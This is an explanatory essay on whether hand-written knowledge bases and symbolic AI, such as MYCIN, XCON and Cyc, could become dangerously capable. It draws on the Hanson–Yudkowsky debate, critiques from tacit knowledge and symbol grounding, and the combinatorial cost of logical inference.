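# Does modelling human knowledge explicitly create dangerously capable AI?

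## What is explicit knowledge modelling, and what exactly is the claim?

Explicit knowledge modelling means writing knowledge down as labelled concepts, relations and rules that people can read and a program can use. It belongs to symbolic AI, the branch of AI in which programs manipulate symbols under stated rules. It has been used to build programs that advise doctors, the stores of facts behind web search engines, and Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down human common sense by hand. The large language models behind today's chatbots instead get their abilities from training on text, without anyone writing their knowledge down.

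The claim is that explicit knowledge modelling does not by itself produce dangerously capable AI, meaning AI that could cause a catastrophe through its own actions or through the power it gives its users. If this is true, people who worry about AI catastrophe can mostly leave such projects alone. Whether it is true depends on what these systems contain and how they reach conclusions.

### What such a system contains

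A concept is a kind of thing, such as "drug" or "patient". A relation links things, as "is allergic to" links a patient to a substance. A rule states what follows when certain conditions hold.

An ontology is the list of kinds of things and relations that a system recognises. The encyclopedia entry *Ontology (Definition)* (Gruber, 2008) breaks it down into classes, attributes and relationships, together with constraints on using them consistently. A hospital's ontology might specify that patients and drugs are separate classes and that only a patient can have an allergy, without mentioning any particular patient. Much of an ontology is convention. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two ontologies for events. One defines an event as having exactly one venue and one starting time, and the other allows several of each. The Olympics count as an event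 only under the second.

The particular facts go into a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules in a formal language. A knowledge graph is a simpler knowledge base, made of entities joined by labelled links. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) represents every link as a triple $(h, r, t)$ of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. "Santiago is the capital of Chile" fits this form more easily than "All capitals are cities", which is about everything of a kind. Hogan and colleagues note that statements like the second call for an ontology or a rule. Together, the two statements imply that Santiago is a city, though nobody entered that fact. According to *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023), the ontology is usually a small part of a knowledge graph, or has few logical axioms, while the number of individual entries can be huge.

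An inference engine is the program that derives new statements from those in a knowledge base. It needs an unambiguous notation. In Cyc's notation, `(#$isa #$DouglasLenat #$AIResearcher)` means that Douglas Lenat is an AI researcher (the example is from the Cyc entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI). A Cyc rule looks similar but contains variables, which the engine can replace with any suitable name.

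An expert system applies hand-written rules to one specialist task. The best known is MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections. A course page, *MYCIN*, reproduces one of its rules: if the infection is a primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood with no other known source), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is "suggestive evidence" (weight 0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. Someone had to get that rule from a specialist. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* uses the term "knowledge engineering" for this work of mapping an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base.

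### Ada and the penicillin

A system small enough to run by hand shows what an inference engine does. It has two facts and one rule, and the question marks indicate variables.

```
Fact 1   memberOf(penicillin, betaLactam)
Fact 2   allergicTo(Ada, betaLactam)

Rule     IF    allergicTo(?patient, ?class)
         AND   memberOf(?drug, ?class)
         THEN  mustNotReceive(?patient, ?drug)
```

In English, this means that penicillin is a beta-lactam (a family of antibiotics), Ada is allergic to beta-lactams, and no patient may receive a drug from a class they are allergic to. The engine proceeds as follows.

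1. It compares the opening condition, `allergicTo(?patient, ?class)`, with the stored facts. Fact 2 fits if `?patient` stands for Ada and `?class` for beta-lactam.
2. It carries those substitutions into the other condition, which becomes `memberOf(?drug, betaLactam)`. Fact 1 fits if `?drug` stands for penicillin.
3. Both conditions now hold, so the engine fills in the THEN part and stores the result: `mustNotReceive(Ada, penicillin)`.
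4. It runs the rule again over the enlarged store. Nothing new follows, and it stops.

Hogan and colleagues call this procedure materialisation. The engine applies the rules repeatedly until there is nothing left to add. Anyone who doubts the result can check the two facts and the rule that produced it. The rule also applies beyond the case it was written for. If we add the fact that amoxicillin is a beta-lactam, the engine will forbid amoxicillin for Ada too.

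Hospitals run larger systems of the same kind. The rule engine in *Shared Interoperable Clinical Decision Support Service for Drug-Allergy Interaction Checks* (2022) checks, in order, whether the prescribed drug and the recorded allergen share an ingredient, belong to the same class, or are known to cross-react. *The Application of Knowledge-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems to Detect Antibiotic Allergy* (2024) breaks down 15,535 antibiotic alerts from such a system. The same-class check, which is Ada's rule, accounted for 27.9% of the alerts, cross-reactivity for 42.2%, and detection errors for another 3.3%.

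Correct deduction can still lead to a false conclusion, because Fact 2 may be wrong, and it often is. *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy "safety alert" with beta-lactam medication history* (Olans, Witt and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of US patients carry an inaccurate penicillin allergy label, and that more than 30 million people with such labels would probably tolerate the drug. An engine will apply the rule to every one of them, and its logic will be valid. The rules can also be too broad, and then people have to change them. *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts* (Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues, 2026) examines one such change, the removal of alerts that linked penicillin allergy to a related group of antibiotics.

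Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits made a general version of this point in *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (1993). A representation is a stand-in for the real thing and always leaves something out. Any system that reasons widely enough about the natural world must therefore reach some false conclusions, even if its logic is sound.

If a user now asks the system which antibiotic Ada should take instead, the engine returns nothing, because no stored fact has the form `shouldReceive(Ada, ...)` and no rule has `shouldReceive` in its THEN part. A faster computer would not change this. Someone has to notice that the rules are missing and write them.

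Yes-or-no questions are a bit riskier. Cefalexin is a beta-lactam, but suppose nobody has entered that fact, and a nurse asks whether Ada must avoid it. The system lacks the fact it needs, so its reply depends on a convention the designers chose beforehand. Under the closed-world assumption, as Hogan and colleagues describe it, whatever the system cannot derive counts as false, so the reply is "no", which is wrong and possibly harmful. Under the open-world assumption, something the system cannot derive may still be true, so the reply is "not known".

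### How a learned model differs

A learned model is a system, usually a neural network, whose abilities come from training and whose knowledge is stored in unlabelled numbers. If asked what Ada should take instead of penicillin, a large language model will answer, because its training text contained many discussions of antibiotics and allergies. The answer may be good, but the model contains no Fact 1 to look up, and no line to delete if Ada's allergy was recorded by mistake.

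The underlying difference is between deduction, which draws out what stated premises imply, and induction, which generalises from examples. Hogan and colleagues give an example of induction: if 187 of 195 capital cities have an international airport, a program can predict with a confidence of about 0.96 that the next capital has one too. This prediction will be wrong for Vaduz, the capital of Liechtenstein. Induction makes such errors, but it also lets the program answer questions about cities for which nobody has entered an airport.

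Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, place Cyc and language models at opposite poles, because knowledge and reasoning are both explicit in Cyc and essentially neither is in a language model. Most of Cyc's rules hold only by default, however, so its conclusions are not always certain. In one example, Cyc has to work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It assumes that the person is *not* smiling and combines this with rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". After several steps it reaches a contradiction and rejects the assumption. Every step is logically valid, but some parents do not love their children, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof, and it gets weaker as the chain of such rules gets longer.

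Critics summarised on LessWrong say that Cyc's engine cannot take in new data and form new concepts or relations from them. Instead, people extend its vocabulary.

### Hanson's 2008 post

An early statement of the claim appears in "I Heart CYC", a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson from 1 December 2008. Hanson was debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether an AI might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". The post and some of its comments are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

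Yudkowsky had called Eurisko, a program Lenat built before Cyc, possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made, and had said that Lenat then wasted his life on Cyc. Hanson thought that anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take seriously what Lenat learned from it. As Hanson tells it, Lenat concluded that architecture (the design of the program) is overrated, and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat therefore thought people should write knowledge in by hand until there was enough to build systems that could ask questions, read and learn for themselves.

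Hanson makes two predictions about danger in the post. If content matters more than architecture, a clever new design is less likely to cause a sudden leap in ability. And because Cyc seemed to hold only a small fraction of human common sense, it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. Hanson also argues separately that a program that can only draw conclusions and ask people questions is unlikely to be very dangerous, however much it knows.

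The post also makes a prediction that supports the opposite view. If knowing a lot is nearly as important as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. (A later section covers whether they did.) Lenat saw Cyc's purpose similarly. According to LessWrong, he replied to critics that Cyc was not an attempt at a full artificial general intelligence and that other AI projects could easily import it.

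Yudkowsky agreed that Cyc was harmless, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thought most of its contents were "fake knowledge". He proposed testing a system by replacing every English name in it with a random token and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with a little counting and some simple logic. Cyc also lacked probabilistic reasoning, decision-making, sensing and acting. He thought even a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon would not have made a system with that architecture frightening.

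We can apply the test to Ada by renaming her G1, penicillin G2 and beta-lactams G3, and renaming the relations too. The inference doesn't depend on the names, so the engine still derives that G1 stands in relation G6 to G2, but a nurse couldn't use that result. The link between the symbol and the actual drug lies outside the engine, in the people who read the output or in the product codes that a hospital attaches to its prescriptions. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the system has no knowledge of the world. Hanson replied that the test is unfair, since swapping a person's words for random tokens would also wreck that person's ability to converse, and that "conversation is action".

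That last remark creates a problem for Hanson's argument. If conversation is action, a system that asks questions and gives answers is acting in a limited way, so it is less passive than the post suggests.

Hanson's doubt about human-level AI rests on how little Cyc knew in 2008, so typing in more knowledge could in principle remove it. That would not answer Yudkowsky's objection, which is to the architecture.

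### The claim in four parts

"Explicit knowledge modelling does not produce dangerously capable AI" bundles together several statements that could be true or false separately.

1. **Such systems stay narrow.** They handle the questions their authors prepared them for and do not grow into general ability. A system that became competent across many unprepared tasks by adding more facts and rules would refute this.
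2. **They do not improve themselves.** Their abilities grow when people extend them. The counterexample would be a rule-based program that kept finding better rules, including better rules for finding rules.
3. **They do not act.** They derive statements, and people decide what to do about them. This is close to the original idea of a representation, which lets a program work out consequences, in the words of Davis and colleagues, "by thinking rather than acting". Connecting the output to machinery or to other software puts this part in doubt, and so does a user who simply obeys it.
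4. **They do not make other systems much more capable.** A knowledge base might be harmless alone and still supply what a learned model or an agent (a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of goals) was missing.

Hanson's post fully supports the third part of the claim. It also supports the first part for the near future, because Cyc contained so little. The post is more ambiguous on self-improvement than it looks, because Hanson found Lenat's plan reasonable, and that plan was to use hand-written knowledge as the starting point for systems that learn on their own. The prediction that serious projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge conflicts with the fourth part, because projects would want that knowledge only if it made them better.

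### What "explicitly" and "by itself" exclude

"Explicitly" refers to the form knowledge takes. It excludes learned models, even those whose internal numbers amount to a good world model (a representation of how things are and behave that can be used for prediction or planning), so a language model that plans well is not evidence against the claim.

The statements count as explicit knowledge no matter who or what wrote them down. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* lists language models among the tools that now extract triples from text, and Hogan and colleagues describe programs that learn readable rules from a graph. These triples and rules are explicit knowledge, but the language model that extracted the triples is not.

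"By itself" excludes whatever people attach to the knowledge base, chiefly in hybrid systems, which join a learned model to explicit knowledge, rules or a formal checker. Lenat and Marcus argue that any trustworthy general AI will have to be a hybrid of this sort, so the claim doesn't cover the kind of system they expect to succeed. The phrase also excludes the powers that an institution gives to a system's conclusions. One hospital shows `mustNotReceive(Ada, penicillin)` as a warning that the doctor can dismiss, while another lets it cancel the prescription, so the same knowledge base can have quite different consequences for Ada.

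If the phrase is read too broadly, the claim becomes true by definition, because no knowledge base does anything without a computer, a connection and a user, and any danger could always be blamed on those instead. The fourth part of the claim prevents this by requiring a measurement of how much more the same learned model, or the same group of users, can do with the explicit knowledge than without it.

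## Why did hand-written knowledge not grow into general ability?

By the early 1980s, expert systems could do some specialist jobs as well as professionals, but doing one job well brought a program no closer to doing another. MYCIN and XCON, two of the best-documented systems, show how good these programs became and what limited them. Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to overcome that limit.

### MYCIN against the specialists

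MYCIN's builders had already tested the program on blood infections, with encouraging results. But the judges knew which advice came from the computer, and they disagreed about the right treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The treatment the patient had received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a program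 had written some of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable pathogen, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, on only ten patients, so the result is stronger evidence that MYCIN was as good as the specialists than that it was better. Like MYCIN, the county hospital's own doctors never missed a pathogen, but they used drugs less sparingly than MYCIN did. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

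MYCIN reached this level even though, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) point out in *Expert Systems*, it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment cures them. Its rules went more or less straight from findings to organisms. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book by MYCIN's builders, the program chose its diagnoses from a fixed list of 120 organisms. The chapter recommends the method for problems with a "closed world", where a reasonably small vocabulary can describe everything that matters.

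Outside such a world, these programs fail abruptly and without warning. AI researchers call this brittleness. Lenat's favourite example was a medical program that is given a description of reddish spots on a rusty car and diagnoses measles. A doctor knows that cars don't catch diseases, but the program has no rule for this because no specialist would think to mention it.

Even within medicine, MYCIN's builders kept having to account for things that everybody knows. For example, someone had to write a rule stating that a male patient is not pregnant. The builders also had to make the engine apply that rule early, because otherwise the program could pursue pointless lines of reasoning about a man before checking his sex.

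MYCIN was never used to treat patients. Its team had planned to try it on hospital wards but did not, and stopped work on its infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978.

### XCON and the cost of keeping up

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) did put XCON, first called R1, into regular use in its factories, starting in January 1980. DEC sold its VAX computers as separate components, and customers often ordered components that did not fit together or left out ones they needed. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how the program takes an order, adds or substitutes whatever is necessary, and draws diagrams of how the 90 or so components go together.

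Explicit knowledge helped DEC automate the configuration of computer orders. Three earlier attempts had failed, which Bobrow and colleagues attributed partly to ordinary programming, because it scattered the knowledge through the code, where it was hard to find and change. XCON, which stored the knowledge as rules, eventually configured more than 97% of VAX-11 orders.

XCON needed more and more rules. The 1980 prototype had about 750. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) counts 2,500, and Bobrow and colleagues count about 3,500 two years later, after more than 50 person-years of work. By 1987 there were 6,200, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that roughly half of them changed every year, which is about sixty a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC designed a new rule language,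 RIME, mainly to make maintenance easier.

Bobrow and colleagues also classify about 2,500 of the added rules by purpose. Roughly half refined the program's existing knowledge or improved its output, about 35% covered new types of computer, and the remaining 15% or so extended the job to tasks like laying out cables. A large part of the growth therefore went into doing the original task properly.

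Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The company's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon University, before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC later set up a training programme for such staff, with fourteen weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

A rule-based system can improve only as fast as people can get knowledge out of experts, turn it into rules and check how the new rules interact with the old ones. Researchers call this limit the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and faster computers do little to ease it.

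XCON's yearly turnover was partly due to DEC's changing products, though, since any record of a changing product line goes out of date. A technical editor at DEC faced the same changes but could read the manual for a new disk drive and carry on. XCON couldn't handle the drive until someone had read the manual and written the rules.

### Cyc's plan: write down what everybody knows

Lenat thought brittleness and the bottleneck both came from a lack of common sense. Expert systems had no general knowledge to use when their specialist rules did not apply, and they could not learn from written text because reading takes common sense. He blamed the same lack when his earlier discovery programs, AM and EURISKO, stopped producing new ideas (a later section covers them). He believed that if people wrote down enough common sense, one program could support all the specialist ones and eventually learn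 on its own.

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explains why he thought people had to enter the knowledge by hand. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't determine which group is meant, and Lenat held that word statistics couldn't either. A reader has to know something about police and demonstrators. So a program needs common sense to read, but reading is the only way it could acquire common sense quickly. Lenat thought learning also depended on prior knowledge, because people learn things close to what they already know.

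His way out was to "prime the pump". People would write about a million pieces of common sense by hand, and beyond some critical mass the program would read and learn the rest. Lenat expected this second stage to begin in the mid-1990s. The hand-written part consisted of things like these:

- Nobody eats while asleep.
- Other people's noses are normally visible, and their hearts are not.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

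Yuxi Liu's essay *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) is the fullest independent history of what happened next, and draws on archived web pages, talks and press reports. Liu is openly hostile to the project by the end, but publishes the underlying figures. The first plan, from 1985, was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds, then use them as models for encoding 30,000 more. Lenat's team estimated that the job would take 150 person-years, at about one person-day per paragraph.

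The team then realised that it was encoding the wrong knowledge. An encyclopedia leaves out what its readers already know, and that was what Cyc lacked. One test passage was "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To make sense of it, a program needs knowledge of death, war and France, and of why a man might mourn his enemy.

Cyc's hand-written knowledge had gaps in unexpected places. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue, because bronze stays bronze when it melts and nobody had entered the fact that a statue needs its shape. Another time it inferred that every human being was a friend of Doug Lenat, because every person in its records was. Each mistake was easy to fix once someone had noticed it.

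### The forecasts and the result

Liu collected the predictions that Lenat and his colleagues made over the years. "Assertions" here means facts and rules together.

| Year | What Cyc held | What the team expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | About 1 million assertions, which they put at 0.1% of common sense | Learning by reading from 1995, once Cyc had 10–50% of common sense |
| 1991 | Not given | Break-even at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 |
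| 1995 | About 1 million, re-entered in a new notation | Reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007 with the public's help, and all that humanity knows by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | The pump was "95% primed" |

In 2016, Lenat called Cyc essentially done. By Liu's count, it reached about 30 million assertions and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. It had not begun to learn by reading, and it never performed on public benchmarks, the shared tests for comparing AI systems. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who favour symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that Cycorp had published no systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do, so outsiders could hardly tell how much of it was common sense.

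The break-even point also changed. The target was a million axioms in the 1995 paper and 10 million in 1991. The estimate of 1989–90 implies between 100 and 500 million, if a million really was 0.1%. Cyc passed the first two marks without developing general ability and never came near the third, so a defender can still say that it was too small. The theory is very hard to refute because nobody fixed the threshold in advance.

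The plan failed most clearly at reading. In 1994 Lenat's team reported that its software could parse about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*, but that figure measured only grammar, the easier half of reading. In 2006 a system for turning English into Cyc's notation got about half its sentences right, according to human reviewers. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described people checking every rule by hand before it went in, and the two hoped language models might do the translating.

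Liu sees a contradiction in that hope. Lenat had argued for decades that no program could understand English without a large stock of hand-written common sense. Cyc had that stock but couldn't read well. Language models read better without it, and now easily handle sentences like the one about the demonstrators. This is strong evidence against Lenat's theory of why programs failed to read.

Cyc found paying users. A terrorism database built on it held more than 200,000 assertions about groups, people and attacks. At the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, Cyc helped researchers turn questions about heart patients into database searches. Lenat said in 2019 that the clinic's system had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions it used to answer questions were already in Cyc. If so, general knowledge written for one purpose carried over to another, which is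 some evidence in Lenat's favour. But nobody published a comparison with a plain medical database, so it is hard to say how much Cyc's common-sense knowledge contributed. Some former employees, posting on a technology forum, suspected that algorithms written by hand for each customer did much of the work. Liu treats these comments as unverified.

Liu describes Cycorp as financially stable and, since 2016, funded entirely by commercial work, mostly ordinary expert systems and data integration. In 2018 Lenat called it "the last surviving large expert system company". Cycorp withdrew its free public version, OpenCyc, in 2017 and its research version in 2019, and Lenat died in 2023. The company describes itself as a team in Austin, Texas, bringing "Machine Reasoning to the world", and says $100 million went into Cyc in its first decade or so. Liu found a lower figure, $60 million up to 2002.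 Cycorp's description of itself is undated, so it isn't firm evidence of the company's position in 2026. As of 2025, Liu saw no sign that Cyc was approaching general intelligence.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Several philosophers had predicted this kind of trouble. They thought that much of what people know is not in a form anyone could write down, so entering more knowledge by hand would not solve the problem.

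The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in one line in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face among thousands and can't say how. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of lean $\theta$ and speed $v$, the curvature the cyclist needs is

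$$\kappa = \frac{g \tan\theta}{v^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. So at twice the speed, a quarter of the curvature will do. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and someone who learns the formula still can't ride. Polanyi called knowledge of this sort tacit.

Hubert Dreyfus used the idea to argue against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later, with his brother Stuart, in *Mind over Machine* (1986). The brothers argued that people follow rules as beginners but mostly stop doing so as they become experts. A beginner at chess counts the value of the pieces, whereas a master sees that a position is dangerous. When a knowledge engineer asks the master for rules, the master gives the sort beginners use, so the resulting program is competent but not expert. If they were right, the acquisition bottleneck has little to do with slow interviews, because the expert doesn't have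 the rules the engineer is asking for.

MYCIN's scores are some evidence against this view. Its rules came from specialists, and other specialists rated its prescriptions as highly as those of the Stanford faculty. But choosing antibiotics from a written summary may be unusually easy to put into rules, because someone has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and described them in medical vocabulary. Those steps require much of a doctor's tacit skill.

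Dreyfus also argued that applying rules takes judgement. Everyday rules have exceptions, and so do the rules for spotting those exceptions. For example, the rule that you can see a person's nose but not their heart fails during heart surgery and in total darkness. Lenat knew this problem well, and his solution was to file each assertion under one or more contexts, which state the assumptions it depends on. This works as long as something selects the right context. According to a 2010 study that Liu cites, a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one in Cyc's research version, which suggests that some of the judgement once needed to write rules was now needed to file them.

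The argument from tacit knowledge applies only to skills that people can't put into words. It doesn't show that a computer can't have those skills, because a program might acquire them in some other way. It also doesn't apply to the large part of common sense that people can easily state when asked, such as the fact that you have to be awake to eat.

### Symbols without the world

In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol in a program could mean anything to the program itself. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never connects any of them to the things they refer to, such as a horse or a stripe.

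Harnad proposed that some of a program's basic symbols must connect to the senses, through a learned ability to pick out the things they name. The program could then combine those symbols to define new ones. If it had symbols for "horse" and "stripes" and could recognise both, it could be told that a zebra is a striped horse and then recognise the first zebra it saw.

Yudkowsky's renaming test exposed the same gap in Ada's case. Harnad proposes closing it by connecting the words to perception before adding definitions.

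Lenat rejected this argument. He held that physical embodiment was neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding a knowledge base, and dismissed what he saw as mystical worship of it. It is also in his favour that a program's output can be useful or dangerous to people who understand its symbols, even if the program doesn't. Grounding matters most for a program that has to deal with the world directly, because it must tell, for example, whether there is a tablet in front of it. So Harnad's argument helps explain why a knowledge base can't run a pharmacy unaided, but it is weaker evidence that one can't answer a pharmacist's questions.

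### The machine that was told the sums

Yudkowsky's essay "Artificial Addition" (2007) makes a different argument against hand-entered facts. He imagines a civilisation whose people add numbers by instinct, without knowing how. Their engineers try to build adding machines by storing answers, such as that seven plus six is thirteen, but the machines fail on any sum that isn't stored. Some engineers propose storing far more sums, and others propose a machine that understands language, so that it can collect sums by reading. Nobody has discovered how addition works, so every proposal is a way to get answers without that knowledge.

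Addition shows how large the engineers' problem is. A machine that stores the answer for every ordered pair of numbers below a million needs $10^{12}$ entries. Someone who has learned column addition needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying to add any of those pairs, and larger numbers too.

Cyc fits the parable in some ways. A person with common sense knows that a halved table is no longer a table, and Cyc's staff recorded that judgment. They did not record whatever enabled the person to make it, which would also enable them to judge a halved guitar sensibly. On this view, Cyc's staff were writing down the outputs of common sense, and 30 million outputs are still a small part of the endless number it can produce.

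But Cyc stored more than single answers. Its rules contain variables, so its rule about peanut butter covers every lump of it. Column addition is also explicit knowledge, a rule that people can read and a program can follow, and it works perfectly. So the parable shows that explicit rules generalise well when the people writing them understand the process that produces the answers, as with addition, and badly when they can only report results. Cyc was in the worse position because nobody could say how common sense works.

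The complaint about stored answers in Yudkowsky's parable has held up better than his suggestion that builders need the missing insight first. He mocks people who hope arithmetic will "emerge" from a system they don't understand, but language models have since gained a great deal of ability from training without their makers understanding how it works inside.

### Too little knowledge, or the wrong kind?

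Lenat answered all these critics that no earlier system had contained enough knowledge to settle the question. In a 1991 paper, he and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, set out the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a program performs well mainly because of the knowledge it contains. They thought people handle unfamiliar situations by falling back on general knowledge or drawing an analogy from a distant field. A program with a few thousand rules about infections can do neither, so it is brittle.

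This hypothesis is reasonable, and its predictions differ from those of its rivals. If Cyc simply needed more knowledge to prime the pump, each new assertion should have become cheaper to add as the total grew. Liu puts the cost at about $5 per assertion from 1990 to 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. This drop is consistent with Lenat's theory but could have other causes. By then Cycorp was doing mostly commercial work, and business rules that a customer has already written down are easier to enter than commonsense facts. Liu also notes that most industries get cheaper with practice. The pump theory's main prediction was that people would eventually no longer have to enter the knowledge themselves, and that never happened.

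Cycorp could have run a better test by giving versions of Cyc with 1, 10 and 30 million assertions the same questions, written by outsiders and not seen by staff in advance. Steady improvement would have supported the view that Cyc had too little knowledge. Flat scores, or gains only on topics that staff had recently worked on, would have suggested that it had the wrong kind. No such result is public.

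When someone fixes a system's mistake by adding a missing fact, the fix may also correct many related mistakes, or only that one. *Major Lessons from This Work* distinguishes missing rules, which are fairly easy to supply, from an unsuitable set of basic concepts, which is much harder to correct. On some problems that did not suit MYCIN's framework, its builders had to abandon the approach. They also admit that they were always tempted to add more rules before questioning the framework, and so would be slow to notice a fundamental limitation. Lenat's team was aware of this risk, since it replaced Cyc's whole notation around 1990. But a project guided by the theory that more knowledge will solve the problem has an unusually strong reason to keep adding it.

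The existing evidence suggests that hand-written knowledge is the wrong kind for general ability, or at least not enough on its own. Cyc was the longest and best-funded attempt of its sort, and it passed several of its own milestones, but the expected general ability did not appear. However, Cyc was a single project with one notation and one leader, and it published very little. Its failure doesn't prove that explicit knowledge can never support general ability, just as DEC's three failed attempts to automate the configuring of computers didn't prove that it was impossible.

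Which explanation is right also affects how long the limit will last. If the trouble was mainly the amount of labour, language models may remove it, because they can turn text into facts and rules much faster than Lenat's staff could. If people can't state the knowledge that matters, or can only record its results, faster writing will produce a much larger Cyc with the same weaknesses.

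## Can logical inference turn many facts into competent reasoning?

Even if language models could write down all of common sense overnight, without the labour that slowed Lenat's team, an inference engine would still have to find the few statements that answer a given question among hundreds of millions that don't. That search tends to get harder as the knowledge base grows, and nobody has found a general way to make it easy.

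### How fast the possibilities multiply

The rule about Ada's allergy has three variables, which stand for a patient, a class of drugs and a drug. An engine with no idea which names belong where would have to try every name in every place. For a rule with $k$ variables and a store with $n$ named things, the number of combinations is

$$n^k$$

With 1,000 names, Ada's rule has a billion instances. A rule about drug interactions might need a fourth variable, say for an enzyme that two drugs both depend on, and would then have a trillion instances. An engine that checked a million instances a second would need more than eleven days to check them all. If the hospital doubled the number of names, it would need about six months.

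Real engines avoid most of this work. In Ada's case, the engine first looked up who was allergic to what, and then which drugs belonged to that class, so it never tested whether penicillin was allergic to Ada. But this kind of indexing helps less when an answer needs a long chain of rules. If ten rules apply at every step, there are ten billion chains of ten steps, and the engine can't determine in advance which leads to the answer.

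Rules save a great deal of writing, but one drawback is this extra searching. Lenat and Marcus give an example of the savings from biology. To record that no moose is a mouse, and do the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, Cyc's staff would have needed on the order of a hundred million statements. Instead, they gave Cyc the standard classification of species and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

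Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from Cyc's contents could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps trillions of trillions. They count this as a strength because Cyc can work out any of these conclusions when asked, such as how many thumbs Lincoln's great-grandmother had. It is also a problem, because hardly any of them are worth having. Doyle (1987) points out in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* that most valid deductions from a set of beliefs are a waste of effort, and that the facts alone don't determine which ones are worth making.

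### The price of a more expressive language

Designers can make inference faster by limiting what the language used to state facts can express. Levesque and Brachman (1985) argue in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that for every system that reasons automatically and correctly, either what it can represent is limited or its reasoning may take unlimited effort.

Reasoning with a simple knowledge graph takes little computation. Levesque and Brachman use the example of a small university database that lists each course and its department. A program can find out how many courses the computer science department offers by counting the entries, as long as the list is complete and no course appears under two names. But the database can't record that a course belongs to either mathematics or history when nobody knows which. Levesque and Brachman's main insight is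 that a richer logic is more powerful mostly because it lets people leave such details unspecified.

Incomplete information makes inference harder for the engine. Suppose the database lists two computer science courses, numbers 248 and 373. We then learn that 148 or 149 (or both) is also a computer science course, and that 373 is the department's only odd-numbered course. To conclude that there are three courses, a program must consider the alternatives and eliminate 149, because counting entries isn't enough.

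One such puzzle is easy, but each additional independent either/or fact doubles the number of cases. Brachman and Levesque (2005) calculate that 30 such facts give $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. If a program checks every case, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more facts.

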